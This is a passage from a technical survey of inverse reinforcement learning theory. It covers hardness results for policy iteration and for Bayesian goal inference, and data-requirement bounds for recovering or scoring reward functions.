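A second result in the same paper is closer to IRL because it concerns learning by observation. A fast method can almost always estimate the probabilities of the next value in a sequence generated by an unknown fast process, provided one-way functions don't exist. If they do exist, some fast processes produce sequences that no fast observer can predict. An expert acting in an environment is also a fast process that produces a sequence, so the result supports Kosoy's view that no fast learner is guaranteed to learn from everything it might observe. The result doesn't show how often an observer would meet an unpredictable process that nobody had designed to be unpredictable.

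### Adding noise to the worst case

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 to explain the speed of the simplex method, which solves linear programs like the one Ng and Russell used for their grid. A linear program's inequalities enclose a region with flat sides, and the method moves from corner to corner, improving the solution until no neighbouring corner is better. According to *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025), theorists have known since 1972 that some versions of the method can visit exponentially many corners, but in practice the number of steps grows only linearly. Analyses of random linear programs gave much better bounds, but random programs look very different from real ones.

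In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses any linear program, and then every number in it receives a small random error drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed complexity is the highest expected running time the adversary can cause. If it is low, hard cases are isolated, meaning that almost all the problems near a hard one are easy.

For d variables and n inequalities, Spielman and Teng proved a bound proportional to

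$$\sigma^{-30}\,d^{55}\,n^{86}.$$

The original bound for the simplex method is polynomial but enormous. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) lowered it to about $\sigma^{-1/2}d^{11/4}\log(n)^{7/4}$ steps. Halving the noise $\sigma$ multiplies the original bound by about a billion and the new one by about 1.4.

Another example is 2-Opt, a simple method for the travelling salesman problem. It starts with any tour and replaces two of its legs with two others whenever this shortens the trip. *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (Christ and Yannakakis, 2022) notes that 2-Opt can take exponentially long in the worst case but has polynomial smoothed complexity.

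They then show that the same hope fails for a standard way of solving MDPs. Howard's policy iteration starts with any deterministic policy, computes the value of every state under it, switches every state that has a better action available to its best one, and repeats. It usually runs fast. Christ and Yannakakis constructed an MDP with N states on which it needs at least

$$2^{\Omega(N^{1/3})}$$

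iterations, where Ω stands for an unspecified constant multiple. If the constant were 1, a thousand states would require about a thousand iterations and a million states about 10³⁰. The bound holds for every MDP that results from changing the nonzero rewards and probabilities by up to 1/N. Random noise of that size therefore can't help, and neither could someone who chose the changes deliberately to speed the method up.

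The construction makes policy iteration behave like a binary counter. It contains a row of states, each with an action 0 and an action 1. The starting policy chooses 0 in all of them, and the best policy chooses 1. Whenever one state switches to 1, all the lower ones reset to 0, so policy iteration passes through every combination before reaching the best policy.

This theorem has limits that matter for IRL. It concerns one algorithm, not the planning problem itself, which linear programming solves in polynomial time. It also applies to total or average reward without discounting. With a fixed discount factor, such as the 0.9 used for the grid, Howard's method is provably fast. The noise also keeps zero probabilities at zero, so it never creates a transition that the original MDP lacked. Christ and Yannakakis defend this choice by arguing that new transitions would change the problem. If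 every state had some chance of leading to every other, any policy would eventually reach a given goal, and the problem of reaching it would disappear.

Kosoy's environment can be tested in the same way. Its secret stays hidden only because the Gamemaster's coin is fair. If the coin landed heads 51% of the time and the learner knew this, counting opened bits over 10,000 episodes would reveal the secret with about 98% reliability. The Gamemaster could fix this weakness by tossing ten such coins and using whether the number of heads is even or odd, which cuts the bias from one in a hundred to about five in a billion billion.

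Policy iteration has a similar history. John Fearnley published the first exponential example for Howard's method in 2010, but Christ and Yannakakis found that it did not survive noise, so they built a new one. This supports Kosoy's point in the discussion that the first counterexample to any claim tends to be the most contrived because it is the easiest to prove. For the simplex method and 2-Opt, the contrived examples really were fragile, so an artificial first counterexample is weak evidence either way about whether hard cases are rare in practice.

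### Who has to define the good environments

Kosoy challenged anyone who dismisses adversarial environments to define a natural class that excludes them but is still rich enough to contain, for example, other agents as complex as the learner. Many "no free lunch" theorems prove that something desirable is impossible in general, for instance that no agent can be intelligent in every environment. One respondent argued that, in practice, the environments that cause these failures have to behave like a clever enemy of that particular agent, so one can disregard them without a formal definition. Kosoy answered that such a theorem rules out a specific guarantee, and that the right response is to look for a different one.

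Engineers used SAT solvers successfully without defining which formulas suit them, so the lack of a similar definition for IRL doesn't show that IRL will fail. But someone who guarantees that IRL will work has to state which environments the guarantee covers. Good definitions are also hard to find. In SAT, community structure seemed natural and separated industrial formulas from random ones, but the class it defined still contained NP-hard problems.

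Including other agents makes this harder. Anyone with an ordinary computer can encrypt a message, so limiting the other agents' sophistication wouldn't exclude cryptography. It might be more effective to require that the environment respond only to the expert's actions and never directly to the expert's goal. This requirement would exclude the Gamemaster, which uses the teacher's secret, but it would take a proof to show that it excludes every other way of hiding a goal. It would also exclude some ordinary situations, such as a sale in which the salesperson already knows what the customer wants.

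Another approach is to allow an opponent but seek a weaker guarantee. In *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues define a game between two opponents, one of whom knows more than the other. They give a tractable algorithm that approximates equilibrium strategies, from which neither player gains by deviating alone, and test it on a simulated cyber security problem. A player can follow an equilibrium strategy without discovering the opponent's goal, so this guarantee differs from the one Kosoy showed to be impossible.

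Kosoy's argument about the burden of proof is best understood as a rule for acting under uncertainty, not as evidence that hard environments are likely. If a failure does 10,000 times as much harm as a success does good, a system that fails in one environment out of a thousand does more harm than good on average, so builders should have to show that their system fails less often than that. A route planner with the same failure rate might be acceptable. The rule also applies to her expectation that IRL will typically extract some of the important information about a goal and miss a significant part. She offered this as an intuition and invited others to prove her wrong, but it is as much a claim about typical environments as the commenter's.

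### Making "typical" testable

"Fast on average" can be ambiguous even when the distribution of inputs is known. Bogdanov and Trevisan consider a method that takes n² steps on every input of n binary digits except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the exception adds only one step to the average. If running the method on a different kind of machine squares all its running times, the exception adds 2ⁿ steps to the average, and the method no longer counts as fast, although it is still slow on only one input. Levin's definition avoids this problem by requiring the probability of exceeding T steps to be at most a polynomial in n divided by some fixed power of T.

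The choice of distribution also needs justification. Bach and colleagues argue that the noise in smoothed analysis doesn't match real linear programs, because it makes every entry nonzero, while in most real programs fewer than 0.1% of entries are nonzero. The theory gives better bounds when the data are noisier, but solver makers advise users to supply data as precisely as possible. Real entries also depend on one another. In one constraint of the standard test problem PILOT4, changing the irregular-looking coefficients independently by 0.1% makes the old solution violate the constraint by 150% on average.

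In by-the-book analysis, researchers first study real inputs and working software, then choose assumptions that fit, and only then prove a bound. The researchers who proposed this approach applied it to the simplex method. They read textbooks, source code and user manuals, interviewed developers, and then proved a polynomial bound under assumptions about scaling and numerical tolerances that match common practice. They object to theorists first finding a quantity that makes a proof work and then looking for reasons it should be small.

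The same approach would improve the argument about IRL. Suppose a warehouse wants to learn how its experienced forklift drivers trade speed against safety. The owners can check a structural property, such as whether doors, conveyors and other vehicles respond to anything about a driver other than the driver's actions. They can also state a distribution, such as all shifts worked in the past year, simulate shifts drawn from it using a known reward, and measure how often the method recovers that reward. Nobody can check the broader claim that warehouses are typically easy. A new warehouse where drivers compete for bonuses and conceal their plans would need a new test.

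## Which features make goal inference intractable

People can often tell what someone is trying to do after watching for a few moments. Cognitive scientists have a standard mathematical model of this ability, but computing its answer is NP-hard when the person being watched can have several goals at once. Theorists have examined the candidate features of goal inference one by one and proved which of them affect its difficulty, whereas nobody has fully identified the features that make some instances easy for SAT solvers and others hard.

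### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that an observer understands behaviour by running a model of planning in reverse. The observer works out how a sensible agent would act for each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to compare the goals:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions, environment}) \propto P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal, environment})\;P(\text{goal}\mid\text{environment}).$$

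The last factor is the prior, which is how plausible the goal was before the agent acted. The factor before it, the likelihood, comes from a planner, which computes the expected cost of reaching each goal after each available action. The model gives actions with lower expected cost a higher probability, and a parameter β controls how strongly the agent favours them. This is a form of IRL in which each goal stands for a reward function. When several reward functions explain the behaviour equally well, the prior determines which is most probable.

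In their first experiment, 16 people watched an agent move through a grid with a wall and three marked goals. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In some grids the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to goal B. When the agent walked around the wall anyway, participants rated B less likely than they did when the wall was solid.

The model gives the same answer. Suppose going around is one step longer than using the gap for an agent heading to B, and one step shorter for an agent heading to A. With β = 2, an agent heading to B goes around with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, and an agent heading to A does so with probability 0.88. If the observer had ruled out the third goal and thought A and B equally likely, seeing the agent go around raises the probability of A to 0.88.

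Baker and colleagues tested three versions of the model: one with a single fixed goal, one in which the goal can change along the way, and one with subgoals. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) showed that all three are tractable. For example, if the goal can change, thirteen moves and three possible goals allow about 1.6 million sequences of goals. But each goal depends only on the one before it, so the observer can keep only the best sequence ending in each of the three goals and update it after every move. That takes nine comparisons per move, or about a hundred in total.

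### Several goals at once

Blokpoel gives the example of a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble and watches him go to the kitchen, reject a sour apple and eat a candy bar. She infers that he was hungry and also wanted something sweet. The three original versions of the model can only represent this by treating every combination of goals as a separate goal. Blokpoel therefore extended the model to include any number of goal variables, each able to influence any action. The observer has to find the most probable combination of their values.

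With three yes-or-no goals, there are eight combinations to compare. With thirty, there are about 1.07 billion, which would take a computer comparing a million per second about 18 minutes. With sixty, the same computer would need more than 36,000 years.

Goal inference becomes hard when an action has several possible explanations. The boy might eat the candy bar because he is hungry, because he craves sugar or because he wants to annoy his mother. Evidence for one of these explanations weakens the case for the others, so the observer can't judge them one at a time. As with the quadrillion policies on the grid, a large number of candidates doesn't prove that a problem is hard. If each action depended on only one goal, the observer could settle thirty goals separately with sixty evaluations.

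Blokpoel proved that the extended model is NP-hard by translating SAT problems into it. Each logical variable becomes a yes-or-no goal, with both answers equally likely beforehand. Each clause becomes an action that the agent takes if and only if its goals satisfy the clause. For instance, the boy might go to the kitchen exactly when he is hungry, or isn't tired, or isn't avoiding his mother. Because the observer sees the agent take every action, only combinations of goals that satisfy every clause have a probability above zero. Anyone who could quickly find the most probable combination could therefore also quickly solve the SAT problem.

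This proof takes the probabilities of actions as given, so the hardness is separate from the difficulty of the planning that produces them. Although the proof allows any probabilities, a sensible planner can come close to producing the hard cases. Suppose the boy loses half a point for the effort of going to the kitchen and gains one point for each of the three reasons that applies. The trip is then worthwhile exactly when at least one reason applies, and a planner with little noise behaves almost as the proof requires.

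### Which features matter

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a feature k if some method solves it in at most

$$f(k)\cdot n^{c}$$

steps, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant that doesn't depend on k, and f can be any computable function, however fast it grows. For n = 1,000 and k = 5, a method that takes 2ᵏ × n steps needs 32,000. A method that takes nᵏ steps needs a million billion, and it doesn't meet the definition because the power of n rises with k.

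*A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2013) gives the most complete analysis of goal inference. Except for the row from the 2010 thesis and the open case, the table below lists its results as summarized in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017). The ambiguity of the behaviour is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the best combination of goals.

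| Features that stay small | What can still grow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of goals; values per goal | Observed actions, alternatives per action, ambiguity | Tractable |
| Ambiguity; values per goal | Number of goals, observed actions, alternatives per action | Tractable (depending on the definition of p) |
| Observed actions; alternatives per action; number of goals | Values per goal | Intractable |
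| Observed actions; alternatives per action; values per goal | Number of goals | Intractable |
| Values per goal, with plenty of observations | Number of goals | Intractable (2010 thesis) |
| Ambiguity alone | Everything else | No known result, according to Zeppi and Blokpoel |

The first row follows from enumeration. If the son has two goals, with three levels of hunger and a yes or no for sweetness, the mother has six combinations to check, and each check is quick. Limiting only the number of goals isn't enough, because three goals with a thousand possible values each give a billion combinations.

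In his thesis, Blokpoel had claimed that a small number of goals was enough, however many values each could take. A conference paper with the same title probably explains the difference. In its proofs, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues assume a fixed limit on the number of values per variable, so the second condition is already met.

The thesis also shows that longer observation doesn't by itself make goal inference tractable. One can extend a hard case with actions that the agent would take whatever its goals were. These actions give the observer far more data but no new information about the goals.

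The result about ambiguity is less useful than it looks. Blokpoel illustrates p with a list of goal combinations whose probabilities add up to one, and the most likely has p = 0.6. This suggests that p is how confident the observer should be after seeing the actions. If so, the result can't be right unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized solution. When a SAT formula has exactly one solution, that solution has a probability of 1 in Blokpoel's translation once the observer has seen the actions, so there is no ambiguity. But Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that a fast way to find unique solutions would give a fast randomized method for SAT in general.

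The result does hold if p is the probability, judged in advance, that the agent has those goals and everything the observer sees then happens. If each goal has few possible values, the observer can fill in the goals one at a time and drop any partial combination whose probability falls below p. The probabilities at each stage add up to at most one, so if p is 0.5, no more than two partial combinations remain. But this condition is much stricter. If the agent takes ten actions, each with a 90% chance given its goals, p is at most 0.35. Behaviour can therefore point to a single combination of goals that is still very hard to find.

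### Why approximation isn't a general solution

Many cognitive scientists respond that people only approximate the model's answer. Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, point out that this can mean that the answer is nearly as probable as the best one, that it resembles the best one, or that it comes from a method that usually finds the best one. They report that most forms of approximation, if not all, are as intractable as exact inference when the inputs are unrestricted.

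In Blokpoel's translation from SAT, any combination of goals that doesn't solve the formula has zero probability, so an answer even a billionth as probable as the best one must also be a solution. A combination that gets 29 of 30 goals right resembles the solution but may be impossible given the observed actions. Random sampling is also unlikely to find a solution. If one combination in a billion is right, a thousand random guesses have about a one in a million chance of including it.

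Kwisthout and van Rooij argue that anyone who claims approximation makes a model tractable should do four things:

- define the kind of approximation
- name the features of the problem that stay small in real situations
- prove that the approximation is tractable when those features are small
- give evidence that they are small

Their own example is a problem in which some variables are neither observed nor of interest. The mother might not know whether her son had lunch at school or whether football practice ran late. The task is to find the combination of goals that is most probable in the largest number of settings of these background facts. They propose picking a setting at random, computing the most probable combination for it, repeating this several times and taking a majority vote.

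The vote is quick if most settings give the same winner. If one combination wins in 90% of settings, a vote over eleven samples picks it more than 99.9% of the time. If two combinations split the settings 51% to 49%, the method needs almost 7,000 samples to be 95% reliable. For closer splits, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of background variables.

Each sample must also be fast to compute. The number of steps depends on the number of values per variable and on treewidth, which is low when each variable interacts with only a few others nearby. For 100 two-valued variables, a sample takes roughly 3,200 steps if the treewidth is 5 and 100 billion if it is 30. Approximation helps here only because three features of the problem are small.

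Kwisthout and van Rooij acknowledge that there is little evidence for these features. They know of no study confirming that background facts rarely change the winner in human reasoning. They argue for low treewidth on the grounds that limiting it stops machine learning systems from fitting noise, which human learners also seem to avoid.

### Social conventions

The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki offers a different explanation of why people understand each other quickly. Under his "mindshaping" hypothesis, imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms make people's behaviour more uniform and therefore easier to interpret. Zeppi and Blokpoel compared this idea with the theorems and suggest that rituals could limit how many actions an observer has to interpret, that a culture could limit the alternatives available at each moment, and that habits and codified customs could keep the number of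 simultaneous goals low. Teaching and norms could also make each action a clearer sign of its purpose.

But every known tractable case also requires a small number of values per goal, and Zeppi and Blokpoel found no social mechanism that would ensure this. Sharing the same goals isn't enough, because people could share an enormous set of them. Zeppi and Blokpoel conclude that limiting the number of values per goal is necessary, which goes slightly further than the theorems they cite, since they report no result for low ambiguity alone.

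An agent could also deliberately make its behaviour easier to read, as a commenter suggested Kosoy's teacher might. In *Intentional communication*, van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues studied agents who signal while also pursuing practical goals, such as a driver who tries to stay on route while warning another driver that his lights are off. The receiver's task is tractable if the sender has few goals of either kind. A clear signal alone doesn't make it tractable, because the receiver still has to allow for every combination of practical goals the sender might have.

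Cooperation can make the observer's task easier, but choosing a signal is harder for the agent than interpreting it is for the observer. The agent's problem remains intractable even if there are few goals of both kinds, though it becomes tractable if the sequence of actions is also short.

### Considering a few candidates

People may also avoid enumeration by thinking of only a few possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a game in which 100 participants watched someone stack lettered blocks to spell an unknown English word. Only 9 to 11 blocks were available, but they could spell between 145 and 807 words. Participants could add or remove guesses as they watched.

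In their model, the observer suggests words that complete the letters already stacked, using statistics about which letters tend to follow each other, then checks each suggestion with a planner. If the blocks show "ink" and a "p" is available, the observer suggests "pink". If the agent then puts a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because an agent spelling it wouldn't bury a letter it needed. After each move, the observer keeps only a few words, favouring those that best explain the moves.

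Exact inference takes about G × B × T steps, where G is the number of possible goals, B is the planning budget per move and T is the number of moves. With 807 words as possible goals, a budget of 100 and ten moves, it takes about 807,000 steps. A version that suggests two new words after each move and keeps at most two takes at most 13,000 steps.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that this version also matched people best. They scored each model by how much its guesses overlapped with people's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Versions that kept between 2 and 50 candidates scored 0.33 to 0.36, exact inference scored 0.31, and guessing from letters without a planner scored 0.30 to 0.32. These differences are small, and the comparison leaves out 175 of the 800 responses, which came from participants who never changed their guesses or never removed any.

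When the first few moves suggested the wrong word, people and the two-candidate model both tended to stick with it, whereas exact inference should not. These mistakes are more informative than the scores, and they support the idea that people save effort by considering few candidates and sometimes get the wrong answer as a result.

Generating candidate goals doesn't remove the hardness of the problem, because a fast generator that always suggested the right combination of goals would also solve Blokpoel's SAT problems. The approach worked in the block game because the letters on the table were strong clues to the word. Each agent also had only one goal at a time, so exact inference took a lot of computation but was still possible.

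### Are these features small in everyday life?

The experiments don't answer this question, because the researchers set the features themselves. Baker and colleagues marked three goals on the screen and told participants that the agent was heading for one of them. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' experiment, the agent could be spelling any of hundreds of words, but only one at a time.

Blokpoel argues that people probably pursue few goals at once, partly because planning for many would be hard for them too. This is plausible, but the theorem concerns the number of goals the observer has to consider, which can be much larger. If the mother knows that her son is pursuing at most three of thirty possible goals, she has 4,526 combinations to consider instead of a billion. With up to five of a thousand possible goals, there are more than 8 trillion. To keep the problem small, she also needs a way to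 rule out most goals before she starts.

The speed of human inference is weak evidence that the features are small, because people may be solving an easier problem than the one Blokpoel analysed and making mistakes that nobody notices. He proposes testing the model's prediction that people are fast and accurate when there are few simultaneous goals or when one combination is clearly the most probable, and slow or inaccurate when neither is true. Given the problem with unique solutions, slow or inaccurate inference when one combination is clearly the most probable wouldn't count against the model. Even a successful test would show only that these features affect people's performance, so researchers would still need to measure how many goals observers consider in kitchens, shops or traffic.

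An engineer building an IRL system can choose to keep these features small. For example, the engineer could assume that forklift drivers in a warehouse care only about speed, safety and fuel, each at one of three levels, which leaves 27 combinations to check. The computation is then fast whether or not the assumption is true. If some drivers are mainly trying to avoid a noisy part of the building, the system will still return the combination that best fits their behavior, even though none of the 27 includes noise.

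## How the data needed grows with states and actions

An engineer who allows only 27 combinations of speed, safety and fuel can check them all in an instant, but each check needs data. Expert data record what the forklift drivers chose, while environment data record where each available action leads, whoever takes it. A learner can often collect environment data by itself in a simulator. It usually needs both kinds, because the drivers' records don't cover aisles they never use. The amounts needed of each kind can differ enormously, and theorists have worked out how each grows with the number of states S, the number of actions A and the horizon H.

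### The cost of covering every reward

A minimax bound gives the amount of data that the best possible method needs on its worst-case problem. The bound is hard to interpret without knowing what the method must estimate, how it may collect data, and how accurate it must be.

Metelli and colleagues set a demanding target, the whole feasible reward set. They give the learner generous access in return. It can pick any state, action and step and see a random next state, as if it could drop a forklift anywhere in the warehouse and try a move. In the main version of their result it also knows the expert's policy already, so it only has to pay for environment data. Its estimate is accurate if every reward in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set, and the reverse, that differs by at most ε in every entry. This has to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. They proved that every method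 needs, on some problem, at least a constant multiple of

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\left(S+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

samples. A simple method that samples every combination of state, action and step equally often needs no more than this, up to constants and logarithms.

The factor SA is there because the learner has to try every action in every state. The second S is there because the learner has to handle every possible reward function at once. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 next states, and half of them are slightly more likely than the other half. To evaluate one fixed assignment of rewards to these states, the learner needs only the average reward. But the feasible set involves every assignment, including one that rewards only the likelier states, so the learner has to find out which states those are. The number of samples this takes grows with the number of possible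 next states. Metelli and colleagues built half of their proof on problems of this kind.

The horizon matters because an error about one transition can affect the reward at all later steps. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the learner can pool its samples across steps, which reduces the H³ factor to H².

These bounds are good for describing how the data needed grows but poor for estimating the actual amount. With H = 12, S = 100, A = 4, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.03, the theorem with its constants guarantees only that some problem needs about 59,000 samples. The guarantee for uniform sampling, with its own constants, requires about 18 billion. The true requirement lies between these two numbers, which differ by a factor of about 300,000.

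### Is it harder than ordinary reinforcement learning?

Few real learners can try any action in any state at will. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, studied two more realistic kinds of access. In the offline setting, the learner has only recorded episodes. In the online setting, it acts from the starting state and receives feedback on what the expert would do in each state it reaches.

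Each choice of state values V and penalties c gives one feasible reward. Zhao and colleagues' learner estimates where actions lead and which ones the expert avoids, then returns a rule for computing a reward from any V and c. They require the resulting rewards to be accurate for every V and c at once.

In the online setting, their method needs about H⁴S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms, while finding good behaviour for one known reward takes about H³SA/ε² in the worst case. They conclude that IRL is "not much harder than standard RL" in a certain sense. Apart from an extra factor of H, their method needs S times as many episodes because it must cover every V. If the engineer has only 27 candidates for V, that factor of S shrinks to about the logarithm of 27, or 3.3.

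Zhao and colleagues also proved that every online method needs at least about H³SA × min(S, A)/ε² episodes on some problem. This lower bound matches the upper bound for their method, up to a factor of H and logarithms, only when there are at least as many actions as states. Most problems have far more states than actions. With 100 states and 4 actions, the two bounds differ by a factor of 25H, ignoring logarithms.

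Offline, the amount of data needed depends on a measure of coverage instead of the number of actions. This measure is at most about 1 if the records come from the policy the learner wants to evaluate and that policy is deterministic. It grows without limit as the states and actions the policy visits become rarer in the records. The method lowers its estimated reward wherever it has few samples. Zhao and colleagues show that this helps because planning with the estimate loses little reward if the estimate never exceeds the true reward and is close to it along a nearly optimal policy.

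Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) point out in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that this guarantee helps a planner only if somebody already knows the V and c behind the expert's true reward. They also prove that no method can return a single reward guaranteed to rate every policy nearly as the true reward does, even with complete knowledge of the environment and the expert's policy. Lowering the estimate where data are scarce therefore wouldn't supply the missing penalty for driving across a playground, because that penalty is part of c.

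### One exception among ten thousand

A bound that grows with S squared is useless for a problem with a billion states, so theorists of ordinary reinforcement learning assume some structure. In a linear MDP, every pair of state and action comes with a known list of d numbers, its features φ(s,a), and both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in them:

$$r_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta_h,\qquad p_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\mu_h(s').$$

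The learner knows φ but not θ or μ. Suppose the features of a forklift move are 0.7 for "open aisle" and 0.3 for "crowded crossing". The probabilities of the next states are a 70:30 blend of two unknown distributions that all moves share. A learner that works out those two distributions can predict the results of moves it has never tried. Methods for ordinary reinforcement learning can use this structure to make the amount of data they need depend on d and not on S.

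Lazzati and colleagues proved that, even under the same assumption, learning the feasible set requires expert data proportional to S if the expert's policy is unknown. They gave a very simple proof in 2025, which works for the following example.

A courier visits one of 10,000 addresses, chosen at random, and either rings the bell or leaves the parcel at the door. There is one feature, which is 1 for ringing and 0 for leaving, so the reward for ringing is the same number θ at every address, somewhere between −1 and 1. If the courier always rings, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the courier rings at 9,999 addresses but leaves the parcel at one, the only feasible reward is θ = 0, because ringing is optimal only if θ is at least 0 and leaving the parcel is optimal only if θ is at most 0. At θ = 0, the courier is indifferent between the two actions.

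A learner must determine whether an exception exists to identify which of these two very different sets is right. If there is one exception, checking 9,500 addresses at random finds it 95% of the time. The learner can't generalize from the addresses it has checked, because the linear assumption restricts the reward and the transitions but not the expert's choices. Unlimited environment data don't help either, since nothing in the example depends on where an action leads.

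In richer models, the feasible set can also shrink to the zero reward alone. This happens if at every step no weighting of the features separates the expert's actions from the rejected ones. The problem is also hard under several broader structural assumptions that theorists use in ordinary reinforcement learning, because linear MDPs are a special case of them. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that when the number of states is large, estimating the feasible set in IRL requires stronger assumptions than reinforcement learning does.

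A learner that knows the expert's policy in every state avoids the problem. It needs only about H⁵d(d + log 1/δ)/ε² episodes of environment data, a bound that doesn't depend on the number of states, S. Knowing the full policy could be realistic if the expert is a program whose rules the learner can read, but not if the expert is a courier.

### Scoring rewards instead of listing them

Most people would assume the courier's one exception was a slip, or that the house had a sleeping baby, rather than conclude that couriers are indifferent to bells. The feasible set can't show that one explanation is more plausible than another, because a reward is either in the set or not.

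Lazzati and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with a score. For any proposed reward r, it measures how far the expert falls short of the best possible policy:

$$\overline{C}(r)=J^{*}(r)-J^{\pi^E}(r),$$

where J*(r) is the highest expected total reward that any policy achieves under r, and the second term is what the expert achieves. They call the framework "rewards compatibility". A score of zero means that r is in the feasible set, and a low score means that the expert behaves almost optimally under r.

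In the courier example, θ = 1 has a score of 0.0001, because the courier misses one point at one address in 10,000. The score for θ = −1 is 0.9999. A hundred random visits are more than enough to tell these apart, whether there are 10,000 addresses or 10 million.

CATY-IRL, the algorithm that Lazzati and colleagues built on this idea, works in two phases. It first explores the environment without using a reward and records where actions lead. In the second phase, it tests a given reward. It estimates the expert's total reward by averaging over the demonstrations, estimates the best possible total by planning with what it learned while exploring, and subtracts the first from the second. It accepts the reward if the difference is below a chosen threshold. It may misclassify rewards whose true difference is within ε of the threshold.

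Averaging is cheap. For a finite list of N candidate rewards between −1 and 1, standard bounds on averages show that

$$\frac{8H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{4N}{\delta}$$

demonstrations are enough. (The 2025 paper by Lazzati and colleagues has a 2 in place of the 8, which is correct for rewards between 0 and 1.) With H = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the engineer's 27 combinations need about 25,000 demonstrations and a million combinations need about 58,000. The size of the warehouse doesn't appear.

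Environment data are another matter. If the states are just a list with no structure, Lazzati and colleagues proved that scoring arbitrary rewards needs, in the worst case, a number of exploratory episodes proportional to the same expression as before, H³SA(S + log 1/δ)/ε². CATY-IRL matches this up to logarithms. For 100 states and 4 actions, with the other values unchanged, the expression comes to

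$$\frac{10^3\times 100\times 4\times(100+3.0)}{0.25}\approx 165\text{ million}$$

episodes, before any constant factor. (The proof assumes a slightly longer horizon for a problem of this size, so the figure only illustrates the formula.) A real forklift that completed one ten-step episode a minute would need over 300 years. A simulator that ran 100,000 episodes a second would need less than half an hour.

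Doubling the number of states to 200 raises the figure to about 650 million, nearly four times as much, because S appears twice. Doubling the number of actions only doubles the figure. Increasing confidence by reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.005 adds about 2%. If the learner has to score only one reward, given to it before it explores, the second S disappears and the figure drops to about 4.8 million.

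In a linear MDP, S disappears from both kinds of data. The table gives the growth rates, leaving out constants and most logarithms.

| What the learner estimates | Expert data | Environment data |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible set in a linear MDP, expert's policy unknown | At least proportional to S | Even unlimited data don't help |
| Feasible set in a linear MDP, expert's policy known | None | H⁵d(d + log 1/δ)/ε² |
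| Score of any reward, states without structure | H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA(S + log 1/δ)/ε² |
| Score of any linear reward in a linear MDP | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² | H⁵d(d + log 1/δ)/ε² |

The amount of data needed can be large even when it doesn't depend on S. With ten features and the same values of H, ε and δ, the last row gives about 120,000 demonstrations and 52 million exploratory episodes, whether there are a hundred states or a billion. Lazzati and colleagues haven't tested CATY-IRL empirically, and they acknowledge that the assumptions of linear MDPs are too strong for many real applications.

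The theorem about the feasible set still holds, but the learner is now judged by a score instead of by whether it recovers that set exactly. One exception in 10,000 changes the exact set completely but barely changes the score. The original problem was hard because it required an exactness that few users of IRL need.

The learner gives up little, but its gain is also limited. In an example from Lazzati and colleagues, a diner who can choose a muffin, a cake or a soup always takes the muffin. Her true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup, which she hates. A proposed reward that swaps the muffin and cake values has a score of 0.01, which seems right. But a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup has the same score, and a robot that planned with it would serve her soup. The score depends only on how well the diner's choice does under the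 proposed reward, and that choice doesn't show which of the other dishes she dislikes.

The score also depends on the reward's scale. Dividing a reward by 100 divides its score by 100, so any reward can pass the test if it is scaled down enough. Lazzati and colleagues advise comparing only rewards with the same scale. They conclude that neither a low score nor membership of the feasible set makes a reward safe to optimize. CATY-IRL reduces the amount of data needed but does not reduce reward ambiguity.

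### The hidden leaf

In the worst case for the amount of environment data needed, the learner must search for something without any clues to where it is. Lazzati and colleagues adapted this case from a construction that Domingues and colleagues published in 2021 for ordinary reinforcement learning. A small version has 25 states and four actions, the same as Ng and Russell's grid.

The agent starts in a waiting room, where it can stay for a few steps before entering a tree. The tree has one state at the top, four below it and sixteen leaves below those. Each action in a leaf leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability, except that one action in one leaf leads to the good state slightly more often at one particular step. The agent then stays in the state it reaches until the episode ends. The reward being tested is 1 for each step spent in the good state near the end of the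 episode. The expert goes straight from the waiting room to a separate state outside the tree and stays there, so the demonstrations contain no information about the leaves.

Suppose an episode has ten steps, the agent can enter the tree at any of the first three, and the good state gives one point at each of the last four. Without a special action, the best policy earns 2 points on average. With a special action that raises the chance of reaching the good state from 1/2 to 5/8, it earns 2.5. A learner that must estimate the best policy's average score to within 0.2 therefore has to find out whether the special action exists. There are 3 × 16 × 4 = 192 combinations of step, leaf and action, and it takes about 170 tries to tell a 5/8 chance from a 1/2 chance with 95% reliability. Testing every combination takes more than 32,000 episodes, and the learner needs still more to rule out the nine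 or ten false alarms it should expect among the ordinary combinations.

The same reasoning explains the formula. The number of places to look grows with H × S × A. A larger H also means that the good state gives reward for longer, so smaller differences in probability matter, and the number of tries needed at each place grows with H²/ε².

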